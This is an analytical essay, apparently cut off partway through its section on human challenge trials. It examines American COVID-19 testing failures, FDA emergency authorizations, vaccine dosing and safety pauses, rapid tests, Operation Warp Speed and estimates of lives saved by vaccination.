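Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 10 January. Any laboratory with that sequence could design a PCR test, which copies fragments of viral genetic material until there is enough to detect. American hospital and university laboratories often build tests for their own patients, and the FDA had seldom interfered. On 4 February, the health secretary declared that the situation justified emergency use authorizations (EUAs), the FDA's temporary permissions for unapproved medical products. An EUA requires less proof than ordinary approval, only a reasonable belief that the product may work. The declaration was meant to speed up testing, but it stopped laboratories from using tests they had built themselves, because the FDA now expected them to get an EUA before testing any patients.

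The FDA authorized one test that same day, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. The CDC sent kits to 115 laboratories, many of them run by states and cities. *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), a report by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, describes what followed. On 10 February the CDC told the FDA that ten public laboratories could not get one component of the kit to work. Two days later the number was 26. The FDA assumed that dozens of others were testing normally, and learned from the press that they weren't. When the FDA asked the CDC on 21 February, the CDC replied that only seven public laboratories were using the test, but that these and its own laboratory in Atlanta were meeting the country's needs.

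On 24 February the Association of Public Health Laboratories wrote to the FDA commissioner, Stephen Hahn, asking him to let its members use their own tests. Two days later the FDA let laboratories leave out the component that failed most often. On 29 February it allowed qualified laboratories to test patients as soon as they had checked their own tests, and to apply for an EUA within 15 working days. Michael Mina, an epidemiologist at a Boston hospital, told Cohen (2020) in *In bid to rapidly expand coronavirus testing, U.S. agency abruptly changes rules* that he had been asking for this for a month. The University of Washington's virology laboratory was testing around the clock within two days, according to KFF Health News' *How Intrepid Lab Sleuths Ramped Up Tests As Coronavirus Closed In*. By 11 March it had run nearly 3,000 tests.

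Alexander's main charge about testing is therefore right. The FDA knew the only authorized test was failing, and took 19 days to let other laboratories use their own. Some of his details are wrong. He wrote that the kit returned a positive result every time, but a few laboratories could use it from the start. He also wrote that many laboratories had tests ready to deploy, but most developers were short of virus samples for checking their tests. In the inspector general's survey, 173 of the 226 developers who had tried to get such material found it difficult. The University of Washington began work in mid-January, but *Modifying laboratory testing via home brew during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that the shortage also seriously hampered the university's attempts to get authorization.

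Alexander's comparison with other countries also needs correcting. He wrote that by 1 March South Korea had tested 65,000 people and the United States 459, while China was testing millions a week. These figures match a 28 February news story in Science, but in that story 459 was the number of tests the CDC itself had run, and 1.6 million a week was the upper limit of China's testing capacity, not the number of tests it ran. The Korean figure is sound and, if anything, low. The Korean health agency's bulletin for 1 March lists nearly 100,000 people, about a third of whom were still waiting for results. Relative to population, South Korea had completed about 900 times as many tests as the CDC. Including tests by state laboratories would raise the American total, but nowhere near enough to close that gap.

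South Korea also required emergency authorization. It authorized its first commercial kit on 4 February, the day the FDA authorized the CDC's, and had authorized kits from four companies by the end of the month. So the requirement alone cannot explain the American failure; the United States depended on a single kit, which didn't work.

### How the CDC's kit failed

The CDC assigned the design of its COVID-19 test to a research laboratory with two or three scientists and a yearly budget of at most $300,000. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023) reports that the lead scientist asked for about 20 more people on 15 January 2020 and got about 13, some of them part-time. Colleagues remembered the scientist pleading with other parts of the agency for help.

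The laboratory needed synthetic viral material to check the kits, but outside manufacturers could not supply any for at least two weeks. A CDC facility already making the kit's chemicals therefore agreed to make the viral material too. It normally kept the two jobs apart, because a trace of viral material in the chemicals would make clean samples look infected. Staff worked from about four conflicting versions of the quality-control procedures, and the kits went out before anyone had finished the checks. An FDA official who visited in February 2020 blamed contamination and thought the design was sound. In December 2021 CDC scientists agreed about the contamination but also found a possible flaw in the design.

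The CDC's mistake was different from the excessive caution that critics had long seen at the FDA. Its underfunded laboratory made a bad test kit. Staff described daily pressure to produce a test quickly, and they cut corners. BuzzFeed News, which obtained internal documents, blamed decades of neglect of the CDC's laboratories by Congress, past administrations and the agency's own leaders. That fits Cowen's point about weak agencies. The FDA's part in the failure does fit the older criticism, because its caution kept everyone else from replacing the CDC's kit.

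### What happened when the FDA stepped aside

Many of the laboratories' own tests, which Alexander called excellent, had faults. Seven laboratories used the new policy in its first week. One withdrew its test because of contamination, and three others had problems with the design of their tests or the evidence that they worked. The FDA later examined 125 EUA applications from laboratories and found such problems in 82. The agency was judging people who had criticised it, and such problems do not mean that a test gave mostly wrong results. The HHS Office of Inspector General did not establish how many patients got false results. Allowing the tests was probably still worthwhile for a country that had almost none, even with problems in two thirds of them.

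The FDA went much further with antibody tests, which show whether someone has had the virus in the past. From 16 March, companies could sell them without any review if they had checked the tests themselves and notified the agency. By the end of April, 164 commercial antibody tests were on the market. Some performed badly, and some sellers falsely claimed that their tests could diagnose a current infection or had FDA approval. In May the agency began requiring commercial manufacturers to apply for EUAs, and by November it had removed 167 tests from its list of allowed tests. FDA officials later called their March policy flawed.

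This is about as close as the pandemic came to a trial of what libertarian critics had asked for, and it went badly. As part of its response, the FDA took a less drastic step than a ban. It had the National Cancer Institute test the products and published the results so that buyers could see which ones worked. Two thirds of the antibody tests that the institute examined for EUA applications lacked adequate performance data. Independent testing with public scores is fairly close to the star ratings Alexander later proposed for drugs. The same official who described the testing thought the American government had never formally done this for such tests before.

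Staffing was also a problem at the FDA. Its microbiology reviewers normally handle about 100 test applications a year, but in the spring of 2020 they received more than 100 a month. Until February they had required applications on paper.

### Helen Chu's flu study

Helen Chu, an infectious-disease doctor, helped run the Seattle Flu Study, which had been collecting nasal swabs from people with respiratory symptoms since 2018. In late February 2020 her team began testing the swabs for the coronavirus without permission to diagnose patients. On 28 February it found a case, one of the first signs that the virus was spreading in the United States among people who had not travelled. In Alexander's version, the FDA then shut the study down, and for several more weeks nobody knew whether or where the virus was spreading on the West Coast.

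The FDA's rules did hinder Chu, but the order in March to stop testing altogether came from Washington state regulators, who cited Medicare rules, according to GeekWire, citing the New York Times. The team could use its results for research, but regulators wanted a new procedure for disclosing them to patients. The "several more weeks" of ignorance that Alexander describes did not happen, because health officials announced the positive case on the evening it was found, and the university's virology laboratory was testing patients within days.

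*Evidence for Limited Early Spread of COVID-19 Within the United States* (Jorden, Rudman and colleagues, 2020) reports that Chu's team later tested its stored swabs. All 5,270 from 1 January to 20 February were negative, and the earliest positive came from 21 February. If Chu had been free to test from the start, her study would probably have found the virus about a week sooner. Her colleagues estimated that infections were doubling every six days, so a week's warning would have let officials act when fewer than half as many people were infected. That would have been valuable, but less than the ready-made testing and tracing programme that Alexander described.

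In May 2020 the FDA itself did stop a related project, the Seattle Coronavirus Assessment Network, which tested swabs that people took at home. The agency asked the network to pause until it had an emergency use authorization, according to FDAnews' *Regulatory Issues Freeze Bill Gates-Backed COVID-19 Study*. By then it was widely known that the country needed more tests, so this is a better example for Alexander's case than the one he chose.

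### The weeks before the first vaccine

Pfizer announced on 9 November 2020 that its vaccine was more than 90% effective, and applied for emergency use authorization on 20 November. The FDA's outside advisers met on 10 December, and the agency authorized the vaccine the next day. About 2,000 Americans a day died of COVID-19 during the three weeks of review. Britain authorized the same vaccine on 2 December, and the European Union did so on 21 December.

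The FDA was also partly responsible for the gap between the results and the application. In October it had told companies to follow at least half their volunteers for two months after the second dose, and Pfizer did not reach that point until the second half of November. The rule made authorization before the November election practically impossible, and the White House had tried to block it. More than 60 scientists and doctors had also urged Pfizer to wait for the safety data.

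Alexander claimed that the FDA would not have authorized any vaccine without so much political pressure, but the record doesn't support him. The agency had published its conditions for authorization in advance and acted a day after its advisers voted in favour. The Washington Post reported that the president's chief of staff told Hahn to authorize the vaccine that Friday or resign, but the agency had already planned to do so the next morning.

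Starting vaccinations 21 days earlier would have prevented fewer than 42,000 deaths (2,000 a day for 21 days), because the government had only about 6.4 million Pfizer doses ready in mid-December and the vaccine takes about 12 days to start protecting people. An earlier start would have helped most in nursing homes, where roughly 5,000 residents a week were dying. Running the whole nursing-home programme three weeks earlier might have saved up to 15,000 of them. By the same reasoning, matching Britain, which was nine days faster, might have saved up to about 6,000. Alexander's "thousands" is therefore plausible, even if one thinks the FDA should have reviewed the data as carefully as the British did.

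Authorization soon stopped holding vaccination back. The federal programme had shipped about 12.4 million doses by 30 December, according to Axios' *Federal watchdog finds lack of data, resources impede COVID response* (2021), but fewer than 3 million people had received one.

### Delaying the second dose

Federal officials held back about half of the first Pfizer shipment so that everyone who got a first dose would get the second on time, three weeks later. Tabarrok thought this was a serious mistake and campaigned for "first doses first". He argued mostly from arithmetic. If one dose gives 80% protection and two give 95%, then 100 doses protect an average of 47.5 people when 50 people get two each, and 80 when 100 people get one each. Single doses protect more people whenever one dose gives more than half the protection of two, as long as the protection lasts until more vaccine arrives.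 Mowshowitz took the same side.

In Pfizer's trial, one dose was about 90% effective, counting only infections from two weeks after the injection. The overall figure of 52% included infections in the first days, before the vaccine could have worked. Nearly all the volunteers had received a second dose at three weeks, so nobody knew how long the protection from one would last, which weakened Tabarrok's case. On 4 January 2021 the FDA called changes to the schedule "premature and not rooted solidly in the available evidence".

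Britain had already made the change. On 30 December 2020 it extended the gap between doses to as much as 12 weeks, and Canada later allowed four months. The results were good:

- In Scotland, one Pfizer dose reduced hospital admissions by about 91% four to five weeks later, as Vasileiou and colleagues found in 2021.
- Payne and colleagues, who studied British health workers, found that a gap of about ten weeks produced roughly twice the level of neutralising antibodies of a gap of three to four weeks.
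- Voysey and colleagues reported that two doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine were 81% effective when the gap was at least 12 weeks, but 55% when it was under six.

Imai and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the longer gap between doses had prevented about 10,100 deaths in England by September 2021. The estimate comes from a model, since no country ran both policies at once, but the trial and hospital data also support the longer gap. In 2022 the CDC began to recommend an eight-week gap for some people, mainly young men.

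Luck also played some part in the policy's success. Against the Delta variant, which spread in Britain from the spring of 2021, one dose was only about 31% effective at preventing symptoms, while two Pfizer doses were 88% effective. At those rates, giving two doses to one person prevents more symptomatic cases than giving one dose each to two people. Britain shortened the gap between doses to eight weeks for older people in May. If Delta had arrived in January, the FDA's caution would look much wiser. But Tabarrok was right for the variants common that winter, and this is the best-supported of all the recommendations these writers made.

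### AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and blood clots

Denmark, Norway and Iceland suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine on 11 March 2021 after reports of blood clots. Germany, France, Italy and Spain followed four days later. On 18 March, Mowshowitz called the suspensions "ludicrously stupid several times over". He argued that vaccinated people had no more clots than expected by chance, as the World Health Organization and the European drug regulator had also indicated. He added that even if the vaccine had caused every clot and all had been fatal, its benefits would still outweigh the harm by multiple orders of magnitude.

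His first argument was wrong. Ordinary clots are common, so a count of all clots can hide a small number of unusual ones. Doctors in Norway and Germany had noticed clots in the veins of the brain, along with low platelet counts, in fairly young and healthy people. Pottegård and colleagues later examined about 281,000 Danes and Norwegians who had received the vaccine. They found seven cases of clots in the brain's veins where they would have expected 0.3. Regulators now accept that the vaccine causes this rare and often fatal syndrome.

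Age and the local infection rate determined whether the vaccine was still worth taking. In April 2021 the Winton Centre at the University of Cambridge compared the risks of the vaccine and the virus over 16 weeks, assuming the low infection rate Britain had that March.

| Age | Intensive-care admissions prevented per 100,000 people | Serious clotting cases per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
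| 30–39 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 40–49 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| 50–59 | 10.5 | 0.4 |
| 60–69 | 14.1 | 0.2 |

For people in their sixties the benefit was about 70 times the risk, close to what Mowshowitz had claimed, but for people in their twenties the risk was slightly greater than the benefit. Britain kept using the vaccine but offered under-30s a different one, and in May extended this to under-40s.

Most European countries resumed using the AstraZeneca vaccine within about ten days. Denmark did not, and on 14 April it dropped the vaccine from its national programme. Danish officials put the risk of the syndrome at about one in 40,000. They pointed out that the epidemic was under control, most of the oldest people had already been vaccinated, and other vaccines were on the way. They said they would have decided differently in a worse epidemic.

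A rough calculation shows why this was reasonable. Suppose a country switches a million adults under 50 to another vaccine, and each waits four weeks longer. If 1% catch the virus in that time and one in 3,000 of those dies, the delay causes about three deaths. A million injections of the original vaccine would have caused 25 cases of the syndrome and, if a fifth were fatal, five deaths. With five times as much infection, the delay would cause about 17 deaths and the switch would be a mistake. The calculation leaves out anyone the infected would go on to infect, which weakens the case for Denmark's decision, but it shows that the decision was close and depended on local conditions.

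When rationalists later argued about this case, some of Mowshowitz's defenders replied that Denmark's numbers could not excuse the other countries that suspended the vaccine, and that the pauses damaged confidence in vaccination. They have a point about Italy, where several hundred people a day were dying. YouGov polls that month also found that most people in France and Germany now thought the AstraZeneca vaccine unsafe. But it is hard to see how Danish officials could have kept offering a vaccine they no longer thought worth the risk just to maintain confidence in it, and people who found out would have had good reason to distrust them.

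The United States never authorized AstraZeneca's vaccine, but it had a similar scare. On 13 April 2021 the FDA and CDC recommended pausing Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six cases of the same syndrome among about 6.8 million recipients. Mowshowitz titled that week's post "Are We Seriously Doing This Again". The pause lasted ten days and gave the agencies time to warn doctors not to use heparin, the usual treatment for clots, because it could make this kind worse. By March 2022 the FDA had confirmed 60 cases and nine deaths, and that May it restricted the vaccine to people who could not or would not take another.

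The risk was real but tiny. The pause probably did little direct harm in the United States, where the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines were plentiful by late April. Critics took the fall in daily vaccinations soon after the pause as proof of the damage, but vaccinations would have fallen anyway because the most eager people had already had their injections.

### Cheap rapid tests

A rapid antigen test detects proteins from the virus in about 15 minutes, without a laboratory, but it misses more infections than PCR does. In the summer of 2020 Mina and Tabarrok argued that this hardly mattered if the tests were cheap enough for people to use every few days. PCR can find traces of virus for weeks after someone stops being infectious, so many of the infections that rapid tests miss are no longer contagious.

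How often people are tested matters more than the accuracy of any one test. Suppose people are infectious for six days and take one PCR test a week, with a three-day wait for results. An infected person then has a three in seven chance of taking the test early enough to get the result while still infectious. If the test catches 95% of infections, it warns about 41% of infected people in time. A rapid test that catches only 70%, taken every other day, gives each infected person two chances in the first four days. Both tests miss the infection in 9% of cases, so 91% of infected people are warned. The real advantage is smaller, because someone whose first test misses the infection is more likely to get a second false result.

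The FDA was slow to accept this. It did not publish a template for antigen-test applications until 11 May 2020, and some developers told the HHS Office of Inspector General that the agency kept changing its requirements. That summer the FDA asked that tests sold without a prescription detect at least 90% of the infections that PCR did. It authorized the first such rapid test for home use on 15 December, which cost about $30. A simpler test from Abbott had cost $5 since August, but Americans could not buy it for home use without a prescription until the following spring. By April 2021 everyone in England could get free rapid tests twice a week.

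The evidence from Britain largely supports Mina and Tabarrok. Liverpool offered rapid tests to all its residents in November 2020. Among people without symptoms, the tests found only 40% of the infections that PCR found, but about 90% of the infections with the most virus. Zhang and colleagues later compared Liverpool with similar places and estimated that the programme had reduced hospital admissions by 43% at first, while soldiers were helping to run it, and by 25% overall. In June 2021 the FDA told Americans to throw away the same test, made by Innova, because it doubted the company's performance data, but British regulators reviewed the test again and kept it in use.

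Some of the FDA's caution about home tests was justified. The first one it authorized, from the Australian company Ellume, later gave so many false positives that the company recalled about two million tests. Still, the complaint that the agency was too cautious held up well. A false positive from a home test usually means a few days indoors or a second test, so a regulator could accept more errors than it would with a drug.

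### What politicians decided

Commentators who blamed the FDA for the shortage of rapid tests often overlooked government purchasing. Britain had free tests because its government bought hundreds of millions of them. The American government announced its first large purchase for households in December 2021, a year after the first authorization, and mailed the tests in January. No FDA rule had prevented it from ordering them sooner.

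The federal government also had no national testing strategy. An FDA official told the inspector general that without one the agency had to consider every application, which is one reason its reviewers were overwhelmed. In January 2021 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the health department had still not published a testing strategy, Axios reported. President Trump's administration had left much of the testing to the states, and Trump told a rally in June 2020 that he had asked his people to slow testing down. In September 2020 the GAO had also urged the department to set a timetable for a national vaccine distribution plan. The administration had promised 300 million doses by January 2021.

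Political pressure could also make the FDA too lax. In March 2020, after Trump praised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, the agency authorized it for COVID-19 on very little evidence. It withdrew the authorization in June after trials showed no benefit.

The agencies accepted much of the criticism. The FDA agreed to all the inspector general's recommendations, including preparing templates before the next emergency and keeping in regular contact with laboratories. The CDC described new quality controls and a plan for running its laboratories in a crisis. Neither agency had the power to create a national strategy, and GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2025), published more than five years after the CDC's kits failed, still said the health department needed one.

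## Operation Warp Speed and the speed of the vaccines

On 15 May 2020, three months after the CDC's test kits failed, President Trump announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the health and defence departments to produce a COVID-19 vaccine. HHS's *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* states the goal as 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. The trade publication BioCentury later recalled critics responding that nobody had ever developed a vaccine against a new pathogen in under four years. Seven months after the announcement, the FDA had authorized two vaccines. That success, by the same government in the same year, is hard to reconcile with concluding from the testing failure that governments cannot handle hard technical problems.

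### How the programme worked

Trump chose Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GSK, to lead the science, and Gustave Perna, the general who had run the US Army's supply system, to lead production and delivery. Slaoui said in an interview carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund that his first question before taking the job was whether anyone would interfere.

Slaoui planned to back eight vaccines, two from each of four types, according to an article by him quoted in *Operation Warp Speed Strategy*, a post on the blog gutsandgrowth. All of them train the immune system to recognise the spike protein on the virus's surface. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make the spike. A viral-vector vaccine delivers such instructions inside a harmless virus, and a protein vaccine contains the spike itself. The fourth type, a weakened virus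 that still multiplies in the body, made little progress. The Congressional Research Service (2020) lists $38 million for a Merck vaccine, which the company abandoned in January 2021.

GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) explains that each of the remaining six candidates had to be ready for large trials by November 2020 and for production of more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. Of the three types of vaccine, only the protein vaccines used a technology already proven in licensed vaccines, but they came last.

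| Company | Type | Production award for the first 100 million doses | Result in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer–BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion | Authorized 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $1.2 billion | Authorized 18 December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Viral vector | $1 billion | Authorized 27 February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | $1.2 billion | Never authorized |
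| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | Authorized July 2022 |
| Sanofi–GSK | Protein | $1.8 billion | Never authorized |

A vaccine company normally finishes one stage of trials and studies the results before paying for the next, because the late stages are expensive and most products fail. Warp Speed removed most of that financial risk through advance purchases, in which the government ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. GAO's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021) describes the contracts. Moderna received payments as it reached agreed milestones, whether or not the FDA had authorized its vaccine, and earned an extra $3 a dose if authorization came by the end of January 2021. The government could end the contract and pay only for work already done. Contracts awarded by November 2020 covered 600 million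 doses and were worth about $12.8 billion. By mid-March 2021, the Department of Defense and the Department of Health and Human Services had committed at least $20 billion.

With the money assured, companies could overlap the stages. One told GAO that it spent three weeks reviewing mid-stage results before starting the final trial, instead of the usual six months. Every company that had begun a final trial by January 2021 did so before finishing its first small one, although all had collected early safety data. Companies also began large-scale manufacturing while the trials ran. HHS maintained that this increased "the financial risk, but not the product risk". That seems broadly right, since the final trials were as large as usual. A slower trial of the same size would not have found the Johnson & Johnson clots, which affected fewer than one recipient in 100,000.

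The military mostly gave practical help. Army engineers oversaw construction at vaccine factories, and the defence department lent 16 people to work in quality control. Officials sped up visas for foreign technicians and used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to give 18 supply contracts priority. Such help mattered because materials that used to arrive within a week were taking up to twelve weeks.

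Production still fell well short of the few hundred million doses that Slaoui had predicted at the launch for the end of 2020, a forecast BioCentury calls too optimistic by an order of magnitude. Companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021 and 226 million by 29 March. Administering the doses was the weakest part. Warp Speed shipped vaccine to the states and left most of the remaining work to them, and state and local officials complained to GAO that they often didn't know how many doses were coming.

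### Why it made sense to pay for failures

Suppose that each of the three vaccine types has a 60% chance of working against the new virus, and that if a type works, each vaccine of that type has a two in three chance of success. A single vaccine then succeeds with probability 0.6 × 2/3, or 40%. Two of the same type give at least one success with probability 0.6 × (1 − (1/3)²), or about 53%. Two of each type give

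1 − (1 − 0.533)³ ≈ 90%.

Six vaccines of a single type would give only about 60%, because they would all fail together if the type did.

The six vaccines cost $12.8 billion, or roughly $2.1 billion each. Backing six instead of one cost an extra $10.7 billion and raised the chance of success by 50 percentage points, which is worthwhile if a vaccine is worth more than about $21 billion. American agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million, so a vaccine had to prevent a little over 2,000 deaths to justify the extra spending. About that many people died of COVID-19 in the United States each day in early December 2020.

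The sixth vaccine is harder to justify, since it raises the chance of success only from 87% to 90%. It is still worth its cost if a vaccine prevents about 7,300 deaths, which is less than four days of deaths. The probabilities are guesses, but even if the sixth vaccine added only half a percentage point, the break-even figure would be three weeks of deaths. The calculation ignores the extra doses that a second or third successful vaccine would provide.

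A private company would not have made this bet, because it could charge only a small fraction of what a dose was worth to the country. Alex Tabarrok wanted the FDA to do much less, but he also worked with a group of economists, including the Nobel laureate Michael Kremer, and urged governments to back far more vaccines than Warp Speed did. He saw these positions as consistent because both policies would have got vaccines to people sooner.

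Some of the waste came from poor manufacturing, not from sensible gambles. In June 2020 the government gave Emergent BioSolutions, a contract manufacturer, an order worth about $628 million to expand production, although FDA inspectors had found quality problems at the company's Baltimore factory that April. In March 2021 the factory ruined about 15 million Johnson & Johnson doses by contaminating them with material from AstraZeneca's vaccine. Congressional investigators later concluded that poor quality at the factory had led to the destruction of nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine.

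### What existed before May 2020

Both vaccines that the FDA authorized in December were already in human trials when Trump announced the programme. Moderna had chosen its design within days of the genome being published in January and injected its first volunteer on 16 March.

That was possible because of work dating back to at least 2005, when Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman at the University of Pennsylvania showed how to alter mRNA so that it did not set off a damaging immune reaction. Scientists at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, had worked with academic colleagues on a related coronavirus, MERS, and learned how to hold its spike protein in the shape that antibodies need to recognise. The Pentagon's research agency awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million in 2013 to develop mRNA. All six companies told GAO that earlier experience with their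 type of vaccine had helped them through steps they would otherwise have had to do from scratch.

Public money therefore paid for much of this earlier work too, but through long-term research funding that Slaoui and the generals had no part in. Some of the emergency money also came before they were appointed. The health department made awards to Johnson & Johnson, Moderna and Sanofi in March and April, through an office that Congress created in 2006 for such emergencies.

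Pfizer's vaccine is the hardest to credit to Warp Speed, because the company took no American money for development. In July 2020 it agreed to sell 100 million doses at $19.50 each to the government, which owed nothing until the FDA had authorized the vaccine and Pfizer had delivered it. The order guaranteed a buyer, and Pfizer benefited from priority on supplies. But the company had started working with the German firm BioNTech in March, and would probably have finished its trial at about the same time without the program.

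Warp Speed probably made much more difference to Moderna, a small company that had never brought a product to market, than to Pfizer. According to PolitiFact, Moderna received $430 million for development in April and another $472 million in July, and government scientists helped develop its vaccine. Its authorization came a week after Pfizer's, and Moderna accounted for half of the 400 million mRNA doses the government expected by the end of May 2021. So without federal money, vaccinations would probably have started on about the same day, but the shortage would have lasted months longer.

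### How many lives the vaccines saved

Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) produced the best-known estimate of how many deaths the vaccines prevented, in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*. They fitted an epidemic model to the deaths in each of 185 countries, excluding China, to infer how fast the virus was spreading at each point, then reran the model without vaccines. Using officially reported COVID-19 deaths, they estimated that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths between December 2020 and December 2021. Because official counts in many countries miss most COVID-19 deaths, they also fitted the model to excess mortality, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years, and got 19.8 million.

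A much lower figure appeared in 2025. John Ioannidis, a Stanford epidemiologist, and his colleagues estimated that vaccines had saved 2.5 million lives, 90% of them among people aged 60 or over, according to EATG's *New study shows millions saved by COVID vaccination*. Their estimate runs to October 2024, almost three years longer than Watson's, and their range was 1.4 to 4 million. They did not model an epidemic. For each age group they multiplied four numbers:

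lives saved = people vaccinated × share who would have caught the virus × share of those who would have died × effectiveness of the vaccine against death

The second number explains much of the gap. Ioannidis's group assumed that only 20% of vaccinated people would otherwise have caught the virus before the Omicron variant arrived in late 2021. In a group of a million older people, of whom 2% would die if infected, vaccination saves 3,000 lives if 20% would have been infected and the vaccine prevents 75% of deaths. It saves 14,400 if 80% would have been infected and the vaccine prevents 90% of deaths. Ioannidis's group also used lower death rates than most epidemiologists and left out the protection that vaccinated people give to others, which accounts for about a fifth of the deaths prevented in Watson's model.

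Watson's figure is probably too high as an estimate of the lives vaccines saved. In the model without vaccines, people mix as much as they did in 2021, when many were going out because they had been vaccinated. Watson and colleagues say that they did not adjust for this. Faced with several times as many deaths, people would have stayed at home and governments would have closed things again. In that case, vaccines saved fewer lives than Watson estimated but also prevented a good deal of lockdown.

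Ioannidis's figure looks too low beside regional studies. *Estimated Deaths Averted in Adults by COVID-19 Vaccination* (Savinkina, Weinberger and colleagues, 2024) estimates that vaccination prevented between 610,000 and 2.6 million deaths in a group of Latin American and Caribbean countries by May 2022, with a central estimate of 1.2 million. Estimates for Europe add about 1.4 million by early 2023. Those two regions have less than a fifth of the world's people but would account for his whole total. A study of deaths from all causes in 141 countries found that vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in its first eight months, according to CIDRAP's *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months*.

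The choice between these figures hardly affects whether the vaccines were worth the money. In *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year*, Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues (2026) estimate that developing and delivering the vaccines worldwide cost $79.4 billion and returned between about $60 and $809 for each dollar. They used Watson's estimate of 19.8 million deaths averted, which is about 18 times Ioannidis's figure of roughly 1.1 million for about the same period. If the benefits were reduced in proportion, the lowest return would still be more than $3 for each dollar.

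Warp Speed brought some vaccines forward by months and added to the supply. None of these totals measures that contribution. They compare having vaccines with having none, and they include hundreds of millions of doses of Chinese, Indian and British vaccines made without much American help.

### Good government, or a way around it?

People who think better of government argue that it cannot be uniformly incompetent, because the department that bungled testing in February was running a successful vaccine programme by the summer, under the same president and with many of the same officials. They think it more useful to ask which tasks government does well and how it organises them. Cowen's idea of state capacity fits the case. Warp Speed had a clear goal, plenty of money and leaders who knew the industry, while the CDC's test laboratory had a handful of staff.

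Sceptics can reply that Warp Speed worked because it bypassed ordinary government. Slaoui and his colleague Matthew Hepburn wrote that it grew from a need to "fundamentally restructure" how the government supports new products (reproduced in Maestro Database's *Developing safe and effective COVID vaccines*, 2020). About $8.8 billion of the first $13 billion went through flexible agreements exempt from many of the usual purchasing rules, and private firms did most of the work. Perna (2021) told the Senate that the results came from "the greatest public-private partnership in modern times".

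More importantly, paying companies to do what they already want to do is far easier than making them act against their wishes. As Olson's theory would predict, a programme that pays billions to a few firms meets little resistance, but those firms would oppose a rule that cost them billions. The contracts illustrate the difference, since officials could get access to the companies' factories only by paying for it. Five of the companies accepted federal officials in their factories and agreed that, if they stopped production, someone else could make their vaccine for the government. Pfizer took no development money and agreed to neither condition.

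This argument is convincing about regulation, though the FDA's conditions for authorization also helped make the trials large and careful. The claim that success came simply from escaping normal procedure is weaker, as the British experience shows.

### The British taskforce

Britain set up its Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020. Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who had spent her career investing in new medicines, soon took charge and reported directly to the prime minister. Her team of industry specialists, scientists and civil servants used much the same method as Warp Speed, signing contracts before the trial results were in. By the end of the year it had secured 357 million doses of seven vaccines for a population of 67 million. On 8 December Britain became the first country to give a fully tested COVID-19 vaccine outside a trial.

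In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, Heather Hallett, the retired judge who leads the official inquiry, praised the taskforce, the government's willingness to fund vaccines before knowing whether they would work, the regulator's new approach to authorization, and Britain's existing research base. According to the broadcaster Rayo's *Covid-19 vaccine rollout a "success story"*, her report cites a study that found vaccination had saved nearly half a million lives in England and Scotland.

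Three months later, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Failures and systemic flaws left frontline workers without adequate PPE* (2026) reached a very different verdict on masks, gowns and gloves, finding that the government had wasted billions on protective equipment. Like the vaccine buyers, the officials who bought it could skip competitive tendering and were paying private firms in a hurry. But they didn't have Bingham's team, who could tell a good supplier from a bad one, so the freedom from normal rules that let capable buyers move fast let these officials waste money just as quickly.

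### What governments did with the model

President Biden's administration dropped the name Warp Speed in January 2021 but kept most of the structure, and by April the government had ordered 1.2 billion doses. In 2023 it started Project NextGen, a $5 billion effort to develop longer-lasting COVID-19 vaccines along similar lines. Britain closed its taskforce in 2022 and passed the work to permanent agencies, but ministers modelled an AI taskforce on it the following year.

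Trump still praised Warp Speed in his second term, while his health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismantled much of what had followed from it. In May 2025 the health department cancelled awards of more than $700 million to Moderna for vaccines against bird flu and other pandemic threats. In August it began to wind down 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. Kennedy said mRNA vaccines did not protect effectively against infections such as COVID-19 and flu. Their protection against catching COVID-19 does fade within months, but their protection against severe illness and death, which accounted for most of their benefit, lasts longer.

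The department said it would move the money to other types of vaccine, including older ones made from whole killed viruses. Killed-virus vaccines take longer to adapt to a new virus because manufacturers have to grow the virus first. In the example above, removing one of the three vaccine types cuts the chance of getting at least one vaccine from 90% to 78%, and mRNA was the first type to reach patients in 2020.

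## The campaign for human challenge trials

Moderna designed its vaccine in January 2020 but could not offer it to the public until December, and testing took up most of the time in between. Some effective altruists wanted to shorten the testing with human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch a disease. They suspected that governments were too cautious, so they lobbied them through a new organisation, 1Day Sooner.

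### Why a challenge trial needs so few people

In a field trial, researchers give half the volunteers a vaccine and the other half a placebo, then count who falls ill in the course of ordinary life. The precision of the result depends mainly on the number of cases. Suppose 100 people in the placebo group fall ill and 40 in a vaccinated group of the same size. The best estimate is that the vaccine prevents 60% of cases, with a margin of error from about 42% to 72%. If 1% of unvaccinated people fall ill during the trial, it takes 20,000 volunteers to produce those 140 cases. If the epidemic subsides and only 0.25% fall ill, it takes 80,000 volunteers, or 20,000 followed for four times as long.

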